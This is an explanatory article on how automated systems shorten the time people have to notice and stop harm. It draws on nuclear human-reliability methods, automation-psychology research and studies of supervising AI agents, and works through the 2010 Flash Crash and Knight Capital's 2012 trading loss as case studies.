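# The shrinking decision window: how automated systems can close the space for human response before anyone notices

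## What a decision window is and how to measure it

A decision window is the time between an event that needs a response and the last moment when a response can still prevent harm. Engineers have long estimated these windows for nuclear reactors, where a crew may have half an hour to act. Software that trades shares, breaks into networks or proposes military targets can cut the window to seconds or less, and the people in charge sometimes learn that a response was needed only after the window has closed.

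In a hypothetical water works, a chlorine sensor fails and its reading drops to zero. The dosing program, working as designed, opens the chlorine valve all the way. Thirty seconds later, an alarm alerts the operator. Ninety seconds after the sensor failed, the overdosed water will pass the last gate before the town's mains, and nobody will be able to call it back. Before then, the operator has to work out that the sensor is at fault, decide to cut off the town's supply, and get the gate shut.

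### The timeline

The sensor failure is the trigger, the event that starts the window. The point of no return is when the water reaches the gate, after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm at acceptable cost. The window is the 90 seconds between them. The detection delay is the first 30 seconds, when no one who could act knows that anything is wrong. The time available is the remaining 60 seconds. The time required is how long the operator needs to understand the problem, decide what to do and act, and it has to fit within those 60 seconds.

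The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes the same distinction for reactor accidents in its 2022 manual, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, NUREG-2256. In the manual, the detection delay ends only when the operators acknowledge the signal, so an alarm in an empty room does not end it. The time required runs until the plant is safe, so the analyst has to count both the moments it takes to start cooling a reactor and the much longer time it takes to cool it. By the same rule, the time required at the water works includes the time the gate takes to move.

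Engineers can use physics simulations to estimate a reactor's point of no return. Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, simulated a two-loop pressurised water reactor that had lost coolant or feedwater, and looked for the latest moment an operator could act and still prevent core damage. In the cases they ran, the crew had more time than it needed. Nobody has an equally trusted simulation of a share market or a corporate network, so investigators usually have to use some judgement to identify the point of no return afterwards from the records.

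Quicker people and better screens can shorten the time required only so far. Some of that time, according to the NRC, goes to waiting for the system itself to produce the information that settles a diagnosis. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022), an essay on the ethics of algorithmic speed, gives an everyday example in which a post that looks like a death threat may turn out, several posts later, to be part of luring a friend to a surprise party. A moderator who has to rule on the first post immediately must guess, however fast the software, because the evidence that would show it is harmless does not exist yet.

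### The chance of being too late

People vary, so whether the time required fits into the time available is a matter of probability. The NRC splits failure into two parts and joins them in one formula:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Pc is the probability that people respond wrongly even with enough time, for instance because they misread a display or close the wrong valve. Success requires both enough time and the right response, so P is 1 minus the product of the two chances of success, or 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc).

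Working out Pt takes some idea of how long different people need. Most reactor crews finish near the middle of the range and a few take far longer. When staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared several distributions with recorded completion times, the lognormal fitted best: a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow cases, in which the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. For a fixed time available A, a median time required m and a spread σ (sigma), it gives

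Pt = 1 − Φ( ln(A ÷ m) ÷ σ )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose operators at the water works need a median of 40 seconds, with a σ of 0.5. With 60 seconds available, Pt is about 0.21. If the alarm sounds 30 seconds later, the window is still 90 seconds long, but the time available falls to 30 seconds and Pt rises to about 0.72. If operators also err one time in ten even when they have enough time, so that Pc is 0.1, the total chance of failure rises from 29% to 75%.

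The σ of 0.5 is an assumption about people who have rarely practised the emergency. For trained crews working inside a reactor control room the laboratory's staff derived 0.28, and the NRC cautions that this figure may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant. The spread matters a good deal:

| Time available | σ | Pt | Total failure if Pc = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 s | 0.5 | 0.21 | 29% |
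| 60 s | 0.28 | 0.07 | 17% |
| 30 s | 0.5 | 0.72 | 75% |
| 30 s | 0.28 | 0.85 | 86% |

More consistent response times make lateness less likely when the typical person can respond in time, but slightly more likely when the typical person can't, because fewer people are exceptionally fast. A designer who allows exactly the median time should expect half the operators to be late. The water works would have to allow 91 seconds for 95% of its unpractised operators to respond in time. In the NRC's sample calculation, the median crew needs 20 minutes and has 30, the same ratio as 40 seconds to 60. But 95% of those crews finish within 24 minutes and the time available varies just as little, so the chance of being late is roughly 0.3%.

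The NRC warns that treating the time available as one fixed number makes Pt too low. This is true as long as most operators would respond in time. When the window is too short for the median operator, uncertainty about its length slightly lowers Pt.

Time pressure also raises Pc. Pt describes people working at a normal pace without complications, and the NRC counts mistakes caused by rushing under Pc. Time pressure is one of 20 influences on performance that Pc accounts for, along with others such as training and fatigue. For most of these, the analyst scales up a base error rate by a weight, which is the ratio of the error rates that studies found with and without the influence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that time pressure doubles Pc from 0.1 to 0.2. The total probability of failure then rises from 29% to 37% with 60 seconds available, but only from 75% to 77% with 30 seconds, when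 people would probably run out of time anyway.

The NRC lets analysts count on recovery from a first mistake only if four conditions all hold. It must be possible to return to the step that went wrong, which rules out some irreversible steps. People must have cues by which they can recognise the failure. At least one member of the crew must have the job of watching for those cues. The cue must also come early enough to leave time for the correction. An operator at the water works who shuts the wrong gate, and sees ten seconds later that the water is still flowing, may meet the first three conditions and still lack the time for a second attempt.

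Second chances to correct a mistake are also less independent than they seem. If the correction relies on the same display or belief that produced the mistake, the NRC tells analysts to give it less credit, because "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI models that write, protect and attack software, calculates the chance that a flaw gets past both its maker and its checker as the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between them, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same cases. When each fails on one case in ten, one flaw in a hundred escapes if their failures are independent, but ten in a hundred escape if they fail on the same cases. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is a less independent check.

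### When the harm is growing

Water moves through a pipe at a steady pace, so an alarm that sounds 30 seconds sooner gives the operator 30 seconds more. Much of the harm that software does grows by multiplying, and there the trade is worse. If the harm doubles every d seconds, the time from the alarm to the point of no return is

d × log2(final level ÷ alarm level)

Imagine a program that copies itself across a company's computers and doubles its reach every 10 seconds, a little slower than the 8.5 seconds of the Slammer worm of 2003. Take the point of no return to be the moment when it has reached every machine. An alarm that goes off at 1% of machines leaves 66 seconds. Engineers who make the alarm ten times as sensitive, so that it goes off at 0.1%, get 100 seconds. The next tenfold improvement will buy them another 33, and so will the one after that. An attacker who halves the doubling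 time wipes out more than one such step at a stroke, because even the 0.1% alarm then leaves only 50 seconds. (Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets, but most of the damage exists by then.)

The value of an extra 33 seconds depends on how quickly operators respond. For operators with the 40-second median response time, it cuts the chance of being late from about 16% to 3%, which is well worth the engineering effort. If the harm doubles every second, the same improvement in sensitivity lengthens the window only from 6.6 to 10 seconds, and these operators are late more than 99% of the time either way. A more sensitive alarm also gives more false alarms, and people who have answered several may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

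### Four ways a window closes

The process itself can speed up. Suppose a stronger pump brings the water to the gate in 45 seconds instead of 90, while the alarm still takes 30 seconds to sound. The operator then has 15 seconds to respond instead of 60. The window has halved, but the time available has dropped by three quarters because the detection delay stayed the same.

People can also detect a problem late even when nothing has sped up. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

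Decisions can also arrive faster than people can review them, even when each one alone leaves plenty of time. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through many steps of its own, asks its user to approve an action every 10 seconds, and a careful check takes 30. If the user checks each request carefully, they will have dealt with 120 of 360 after an hour, and the newest will wait two hours for its turn. More likely, the user will start to check less carefully. Susser separates the duration of a decision from its frequency for a related reason, which is that a system can make more decisions when each one takes less time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents work together.

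Finally, actions can become irreversible sooner. If a bank switches from settling payments overnight to settling them immediately, its fraud team loses the evening it had to cancel a transfer, even if thieves work no faster and the team notices fraud as quickly as before. An earlier alarm would help only a little, but a holding period would restore the lost time. Ghanem therefore treats reversibility and time-criticality as separate criteria when judging how far a program may act alone. The other three criteria are how serious the consequences are, how easily someone can verify the result, and how exposed the system is to attackers.

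### In, on and out of the loop

Whether missing the window causes harm depends on what the system does while people are still deciding. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it, so a late answer delays the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so a late answer comes after the system has acted. Waiting is the safer default for a payment or a strike, but it is dangerous when the system's action is the defence, as with an interceptor aimed at an incoming missile.

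A human is out of the loop when no person can step in. An organisation can reach this point without choosing to, as soon as the time available to respond is shorter than the time a person needs, even if stepping in is still officially someone's job.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where the person's reactions help train the model. Someone who clicks "approve" for an AI agent may now be doing all three at once, on top of the work they wanted the agent for.

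*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they need to. It distinguishes handover, in which a person takes over from a machine that has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, in which the person has to spot the inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The detection delay may be short if the machine can detect that it has reached its limits and sound an alarm, but if it produces a wrong output with high confidence, there is no alarm and the delay can last until the harm becomes visible. The paper also warns of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

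### Why supervisors notice late

Wiener saw that people need feedback to know when to stop a machine, and that someone able to stop it may not have that feedback. When a machine processes data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are.

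In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained, mainly with process plants in mind, why people so often miss information that is on the screen in front of them. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. But vigilance experiments had already found by 1950 that even a highly motivated person can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

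Automatic control can also mask a failure. A controller that keeps topping up a leaking tank holds the level steady, so the operator sees a healthy reading until the controller reaches its limit. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" and advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds has no time for this preparation, and so has very little information to go on if they must act quickly.

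In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on two related failings. Complacency means paying less attention to a machine that usually works. It appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, it affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It led people, both alone and in teams, to miss problems the machine had not flagged and to follow wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Complacency mostly lengthens the detection delay. Automation bias can do that too, and it also raises Pc, because people with ample time still give the wrong answer.

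Researchers have timed how long drivers take to resume control of cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. Mean takeover times ranged from under a second, in an experiment where people only had to brake for a red stop sign, to nearly 20 seconds, where the car gave a 60-second countdown. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. Age made no consistent difference. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

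*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports an average driver response time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the literature. This understates the time a driver needs, because it is measured only to the first deliberate turn of the wheel or press of the brake. The NRC's definition of time required would also include the swerve or stop that avoids the crash. As with reactor crews, the distribution has a long tail of slow cases, so a car designed around the average would give many drivers too little time.

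Drivers with less warning react faster but drive worse. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which reactions were fastest with three seconds of warning but safest with seven, and another in which drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve as the warning grows beyond what the driver needs, then deteriorate when it becomes unnecessarily long. One danger is that drivers mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

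On real roads the warning can be far shorter than any of these. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two vehicles reached the limits of their lane-keeping. On average, one warned its driver 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Two vehicles are a small sample, but a driver relying on those warnings would have had about a fifth of the average time people need just to begin steering.

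The evidence on people who supervise AI agents is newer and weaker. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and rely partly on users' own accounts. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. The agent's plans, tool calls and intermediate results also appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Even experienced developers resort to shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Their central claim is that long use of such systems erodes the skills that supervision requires. If they are right, the time required gradually increases for as long as the system works well and nobody has to step in. They ask developers to build deliberate pauses into the agents' work, and employers to rotate the people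 who supervise and keep their skills in practice.

Ghanem takes seriously the idea that machines could do the monitoring instead of people, and points to a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which programs found 54 of 63 planted software flaws under a strict rule against human involvement. Different AI models, conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can all provide independent checks at machine speed. Ghanem would still have people decide what the system is supposed to do, be accountable for the result, and keep the authority to halt it as a last resort. But how useful that authority is depends on how much time people have to use it.

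According to Bainbridge, a manual shutdown is enough if a process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When failures are somewhat faster, operators can gain some time by using responses they have practiced on a simulator until they no longer have to think about them. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the process.

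## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next ten. The fall began in a futures market, where an automatic safeguard of the kind Bainbridge called for stopped trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover. The exchanges that trade individual shares had no shared safeguard of this kind, and shares in Accenture, a large company, briefly sold for a cent.

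A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a set date at a price agreed now. The E-Mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It pays out in cash, and in May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000. A market maker is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell all day, earns the small difference between the two prices, and tries never to hold much. A high-frequency trader does something similar by computer, but trades far more often and within milliseconds. Nobody in the E-Mini market has a duty to keep making offers, so these traders can stop trading at any time.

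### Selling by volume

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report published that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Before the crash, investors were worried about Greek debt, and by 2:00 pm Eastern time the S&P 500 was already down nearly 2%, as the CFTC's chairman told Congress in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the House of Representatives* (2010).

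Buyers were also leaving. Traders had offers to buy about 100,000 E-Mini contracts waiting on the exchange in the morning, but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the joint report.

At 2:32 a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. The joint report did not name the investor, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that other outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

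The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or duration. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that the whole market had traded an average of about 99 contracts a second over the three days before. At that market volume, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes, but it finished in 19 minutes.

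The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically refused any single order for more than 2,000 contracts and any order priced more than 12 points from the last trade. But the program split the sale into small orders, and the exchange's checks did not limit their total size.

On 6 May, high-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts the program sold. They didn't want to hold them for long, so they resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, which led the program to sell more in the following minute. Tying sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means that plenty of people want to buy, but much of the trading that day was intermediaries reselling contracts.

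A simple model gives an idea of how strong this loop can be. Let B be the number of contracts that would have traded each minute anyway. Let k be the number of times each contract from the program changes hands within a minute, counting the first sale. Volume then settles at

V = B ÷ (1 − 0.09k)

If buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and volume rises by only 10%. If k is 5, volume rises by 82%, and if k is 10, it reaches ten times its normal level. Above about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left or something stops it. A 9% share is therefore modest only while buyers hold on to what they buy. These values of k are made up, and the real one must have varied from second to second.

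According to the joint report, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the program's rule, 27,000 contracts of volume called for selling another 2,430 contracts over the next minute, about 12 times these traders' net purchases. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, calls this the "hot potato" effect and concludes that it sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price.

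Traders had little chance of seeing this on their screens. As with Bainbridge's leaking tank, the readings they watched looked normal until almost all the offers were gone. The exchange showed them only the offers within ten price steps of the last trade. Berman found that offers close to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon, while the total fell from under 50,000 contracts to 15,000 by 2:40 and to about 1,000 some four minutes later. The gap between buying and selling prices, which usually widens when buyers are scarce, also stayed narrow until the last moments.

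### The five-second pause

The price began to fall steeply at about 2:40 and lost 58.25 points, or 5.2%, in the next five and a half minutes. At about 2:45:28 it dropped the last 12.75 of those points, more than a fifth of the fall, in roughly half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, the exchange's chief executive told regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). The final 6 points, about a tenth of the fall, took 5 milliseconds.

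Those last 6 points came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME had a circuit breaker for this, a preset rule that halts a process automatically when a limit is crossed. If waiting stop orders would carry the E-Mini's price more than 6 points, the system paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price.

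The E-Mini reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes. The selling program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute. This was well over twice its average pace during the decline, because trading volume was now so high. The price rose anyway, so buyers must have come back in large numbers.

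A trading program can do a lot in five seconds, but a person can hardly read the screen and place an order, let alone find out why the price has collapsed. The pause mainly gave other machines time to respond, along with any people who had already decided to buy. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The same safeguard had been triggered several times in the autumn of 2008, in conditions that the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes as similar. Still, CME was praising its own product, and a price 5% lower than five minutes earlier might have attracted buyers without any pause.

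### The second crisis, in individual shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets, spread the E-Mini's fall to the share market. As the E-Mini fell, they bought it and sold shares or a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 573 points, about 5.5%, in the five minutes after 2:42, according to testimony by the SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010). US exchanges had a circuit breaker for the whole market, but at that time of day it required a 20% fall in the Dow, and the day's loss never quite reached 10%.

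Many shares kept falling after the futures turned at 2:45:28. That summer SEC staff interviewed the firms that had stopped buying them, expecting complaints about quirks in the exchanges' rules. Berman says the firms instead described how their systems had hit preset limits on losses, holdings or risk. Employees at the firms then couldn't tell whether prices were really moving that fast or the data was faulty. They could not trade on faulty data, and did not necessarily want to trade if the data was correct. Many "didn't know what was going on", in his words, so they cut back or stayed out of the market.

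Berman's example is the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Its shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, and almost 500,000 shares traded in the minute the price hit its low. About $25 million would have bought those shares at the 23% discount, but nobody in the entire market offered it. Five minutes later, the price had risen by more than a quarter.

Each of these firms had a human in the loop, and the firm bought nothing while that person was deciding. Waiting was the safe default for each firm, but it was dangerous for everyone else because the firms that normally bought when others sold were all waiting at once. Going back into the market would have taken remarkable confidence. Even twelve days later, with the trading records of both markets, the regulators were still pursuing six lines of inquiry, and the SEC needed three months to assemble the share data for its analysis.

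With real buyers gone, some sell orders reached "stub quotes", offers to buy at prices like one cent that market makers post to satisfy a rule and never expect anyone to accept. Many of the sales came from ordinary investors' stop orders, which turned into instructions to sell at any price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, so a sale of Accenture at one cent could still be reversed well after the crash, but a sale of Procter & Gamble at its low stood because the price was down 36%, short of the cutoff.

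The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that moved too fast, but other exchanges kept trading them. New York slowed Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10, yet they reached their lows 83 and 104 seconds later. Donohue believes that orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers. His third example, the manufacturer 3M, doesn't fit that explanation, because by his times it hit bottom nearly five minutes before New York slowed it. The firms told Berman that the slowdowns had worried them but had not kept them from trading. He put more weight on firms pausing at different moments and in different ways. The SEC soon approved trial halts that applied to a share on every exchange at once.

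### The dispute over the cause

According to the official account, a large, badly designed sale hit a market that was already short of buyers. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed this up in *Crash Cart* as "no one culprit". CME Group objected the day after the report came out. It argued that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. CME considered the sale a legitimate hedge on a bad day and said traders were already inclined to sell before it began.

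The 5% figure weakens the official account less than it seems to. The program sold 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so its share of current volume shrank whenever trading sped up. If volume grows by 80% from one minute to the next, the share drops to 5%. The feedback loop would therefore produce a low share in the steepest minutes. Berman's own answer was that the sale affected the price indirectly, by changing how other people traded, and that this took several minutes.

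Gross volume is also the wrong measure when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out the investors who ended the day with a large position in one direction. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without it, if everyone else had traded as they did, this group's buying and selling would have roughly balanced. That is a big assumption, but the calculation makes it hard to argue that the program played no part in the crash.

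Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data for studying whether high-frequency traders made the crash worse. They used the CME's record of every regular trade in the main E-Mini contract from 3 to 6 May, which identified the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that traded regularly on the three earlier days but held small positions. They classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Then they measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, and tested whether the relationship changed during the fall.

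Kyle and his colleagues found that the market makers' trading pattern changed on 6 May, but they found no significant change in that of the high-frequency traders. Over intervals of about a second, the high-frequency traders bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, as they had on the calm days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small number compared with a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while the price fell further. Kyle concludes that their holdings were too small either to cause the crash or to prevent it.

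This result is limited because the fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the test may have missed a change over so short a period. The data also leave out orders that never traded, so they cannot show whether a trader withdrew offers. Gensler had told Congress that some of the most active traders cut back between 2:42 and 2:45. The paper also doesn't independently confirm the joint report, because the report drew on an early version of the paper.

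Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, so that a seller in one market had to rely on the buyers there, even if there were plenty elsewhere. They also found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at whatever price buyers are offering. This contradicts a claim by the data firm Nanex that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to take them.

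In April 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader, of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. After his arrest the CFTC said that he had contributed to the crash, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. If so, some of the selling pressure that frightened buyers away was fake. CME Group (2015) replied that its own analysis had found that the futures market did not cause the crash, and that regulators had agreed. That is a questionable reading of the regulators' joint report, which begins its account of the crash with a sale of futures.

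These accounts disagree about how far speed closed the window. If CME is right, buyers were missing because of the day's news, and a slower program would have faced much the same market. On Menkveld and Yueshen's account, buyers existed but the sale couldn't reach them. Kirilenko and colleagues' finding, like CME's account, points to missing buyers, since the fast traders could hold only a few thousand contracts at any speed. The finding also poses a problem for alarm design, because a monitor watching those traders for unusual behaviour would probably not have raised an alert.

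The official account gives speed a larger role and best fits the order of events. Half of the offers to buy disappeared over several hours, and the program played no part in that. Most of the rest disappeared in about 15 minutes, while the program sold several times faster than it would have on an ordinary day. Berman says long-term investors who might have bought at lower prices could not keep up. The shortage of buyers made the market fragile, and the program sold too quickly for new buyers to arrive in time.

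### Where the window opened and closed

In the official account, the trigger came at 2:32, when the program started, and the futures market reached its turning point 13 minutes and 28 seconds later, at 2:45:28. In CME's account, there was no single trigger, and the market got steadily worse. Individual shares turned later, Procter & Gamble at 2:47:15 and Accenture at 2:47:54.

It is harder to tell when people first noticed the problem. Exchanges were finding their order books thin by around 2:30, before the sale had even begun. Shortly before 2:40, Nasdaq and BATS stopped relying on quotes from another exchange that had been slow to respond. Both were signs of strain, but neither revealed a runaway sale. The best marker is probably 2:42, when active traders began to cut back, although some of that may have been software reaching its limits. That would put the detection delay at about ten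 minutes and leave three and a half minutes before the pause.

Someone on the seller's side who was watching the program could presumably have stopped it much faster than that. The traders who noticed the fall, however, knew neither the size of the sale nor the rule behind it, and when they protected themselves by pulling out of the market, they left the program with even fewer buyers.

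## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in August 2012

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a stockbroker and market maker in New Jersey, bought and sold millions of shares that no customer had ordered. It ran for about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 and cost the firm more than $460 million. The people who noticed the trouble at Knight worked for the firm that ran the program, whereas most of the traders who noticed the Flash Crash had no control over the program that was selling.

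The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### The missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. A router like this has to track how many shares the child orders have bought, so that it stops sending them once, for example, a customer's order for 1,000 shares has been filled.

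In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Two years later its programmers moved the function that counted completed shares to an earlier step in the router's sequence, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, and the fault did no harm for seven years because nothing switched the feature on.

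Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced a program to offer small investors slightly better prices, starting on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. To mark eligible orders, the programmers reused a yes-or-no setting, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" would send an order to the new program on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with only the old code.

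Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check. Staging an installation protects against a faulty update reaching every machine at once, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, but the danger at Knight came from the server that missed the update.

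When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders, however many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. The 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order.

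### The 97 emails

The missed server triggered the event, so the decision window opened days before the first loss. Until 9:30 on 1 August, Knight could have prevented all the harm by updating that server or taking it out of service. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event.

A more direct warning came on the morning itself, when one of Knight's internal systems began sending automatic emails at 8:01 about customer orders flagged for trading before the official opening. The emails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them to a group of employees.

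Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them on arrival. The wording can't have helped, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, and a message that it was disabled might not have seemed new even to someone who opened it. To see the danger, a reader had to know that the new code should have replaced Power Peg on every server. The SEC does not mention how many similar emails the group received on a normal day, so it is hard to judge how easy these were to miss.

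Nobody acknowledged the emails, so the problem remained undetected. If an employee had understood the first one, 89 minutes would probably have been plenty of time to find the missed server or hold back the flagged orders.

### After the opening bell

Once the losses began, people noticed quickly. Senior Knight staff saw a large position building up at the opening in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes". The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the first call at about 9:35. The detection delay in this second, much shorter window was therefore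 five minutes at most. Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and how to stop it.

Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, was little help. It showed positions only after the trades had gone through, and it could not stop an order. It also did not show the limits that applied to those positions, so anyone looking at the screen had to know already that the 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

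Staff also could not tell where the trades were coming from, because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources. They looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. The emails had named both the router and the old feature, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to repair the system while it was still sending orders. In one attempt they undid that morning's software change, a natural thing to try, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. But the new code had kept those servers from running the old code, Power Peg. Without the new code, flagged orders started Power Peg on those servers too, spreading the fault beyond the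 one server where it began.

The SEC does not say when this failed repair took place. In a New York Times analysis cited by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, volume on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level. The failed repair may account for part of that climb, but it is impossible to tell how much without knowing when it happened.

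Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses whatever the fault was, so the team did not need to diagnose it first. The SEC criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told the newspaper that losses lasting even a minute or two would have surprised him, because on these timescales "that is an eternity".

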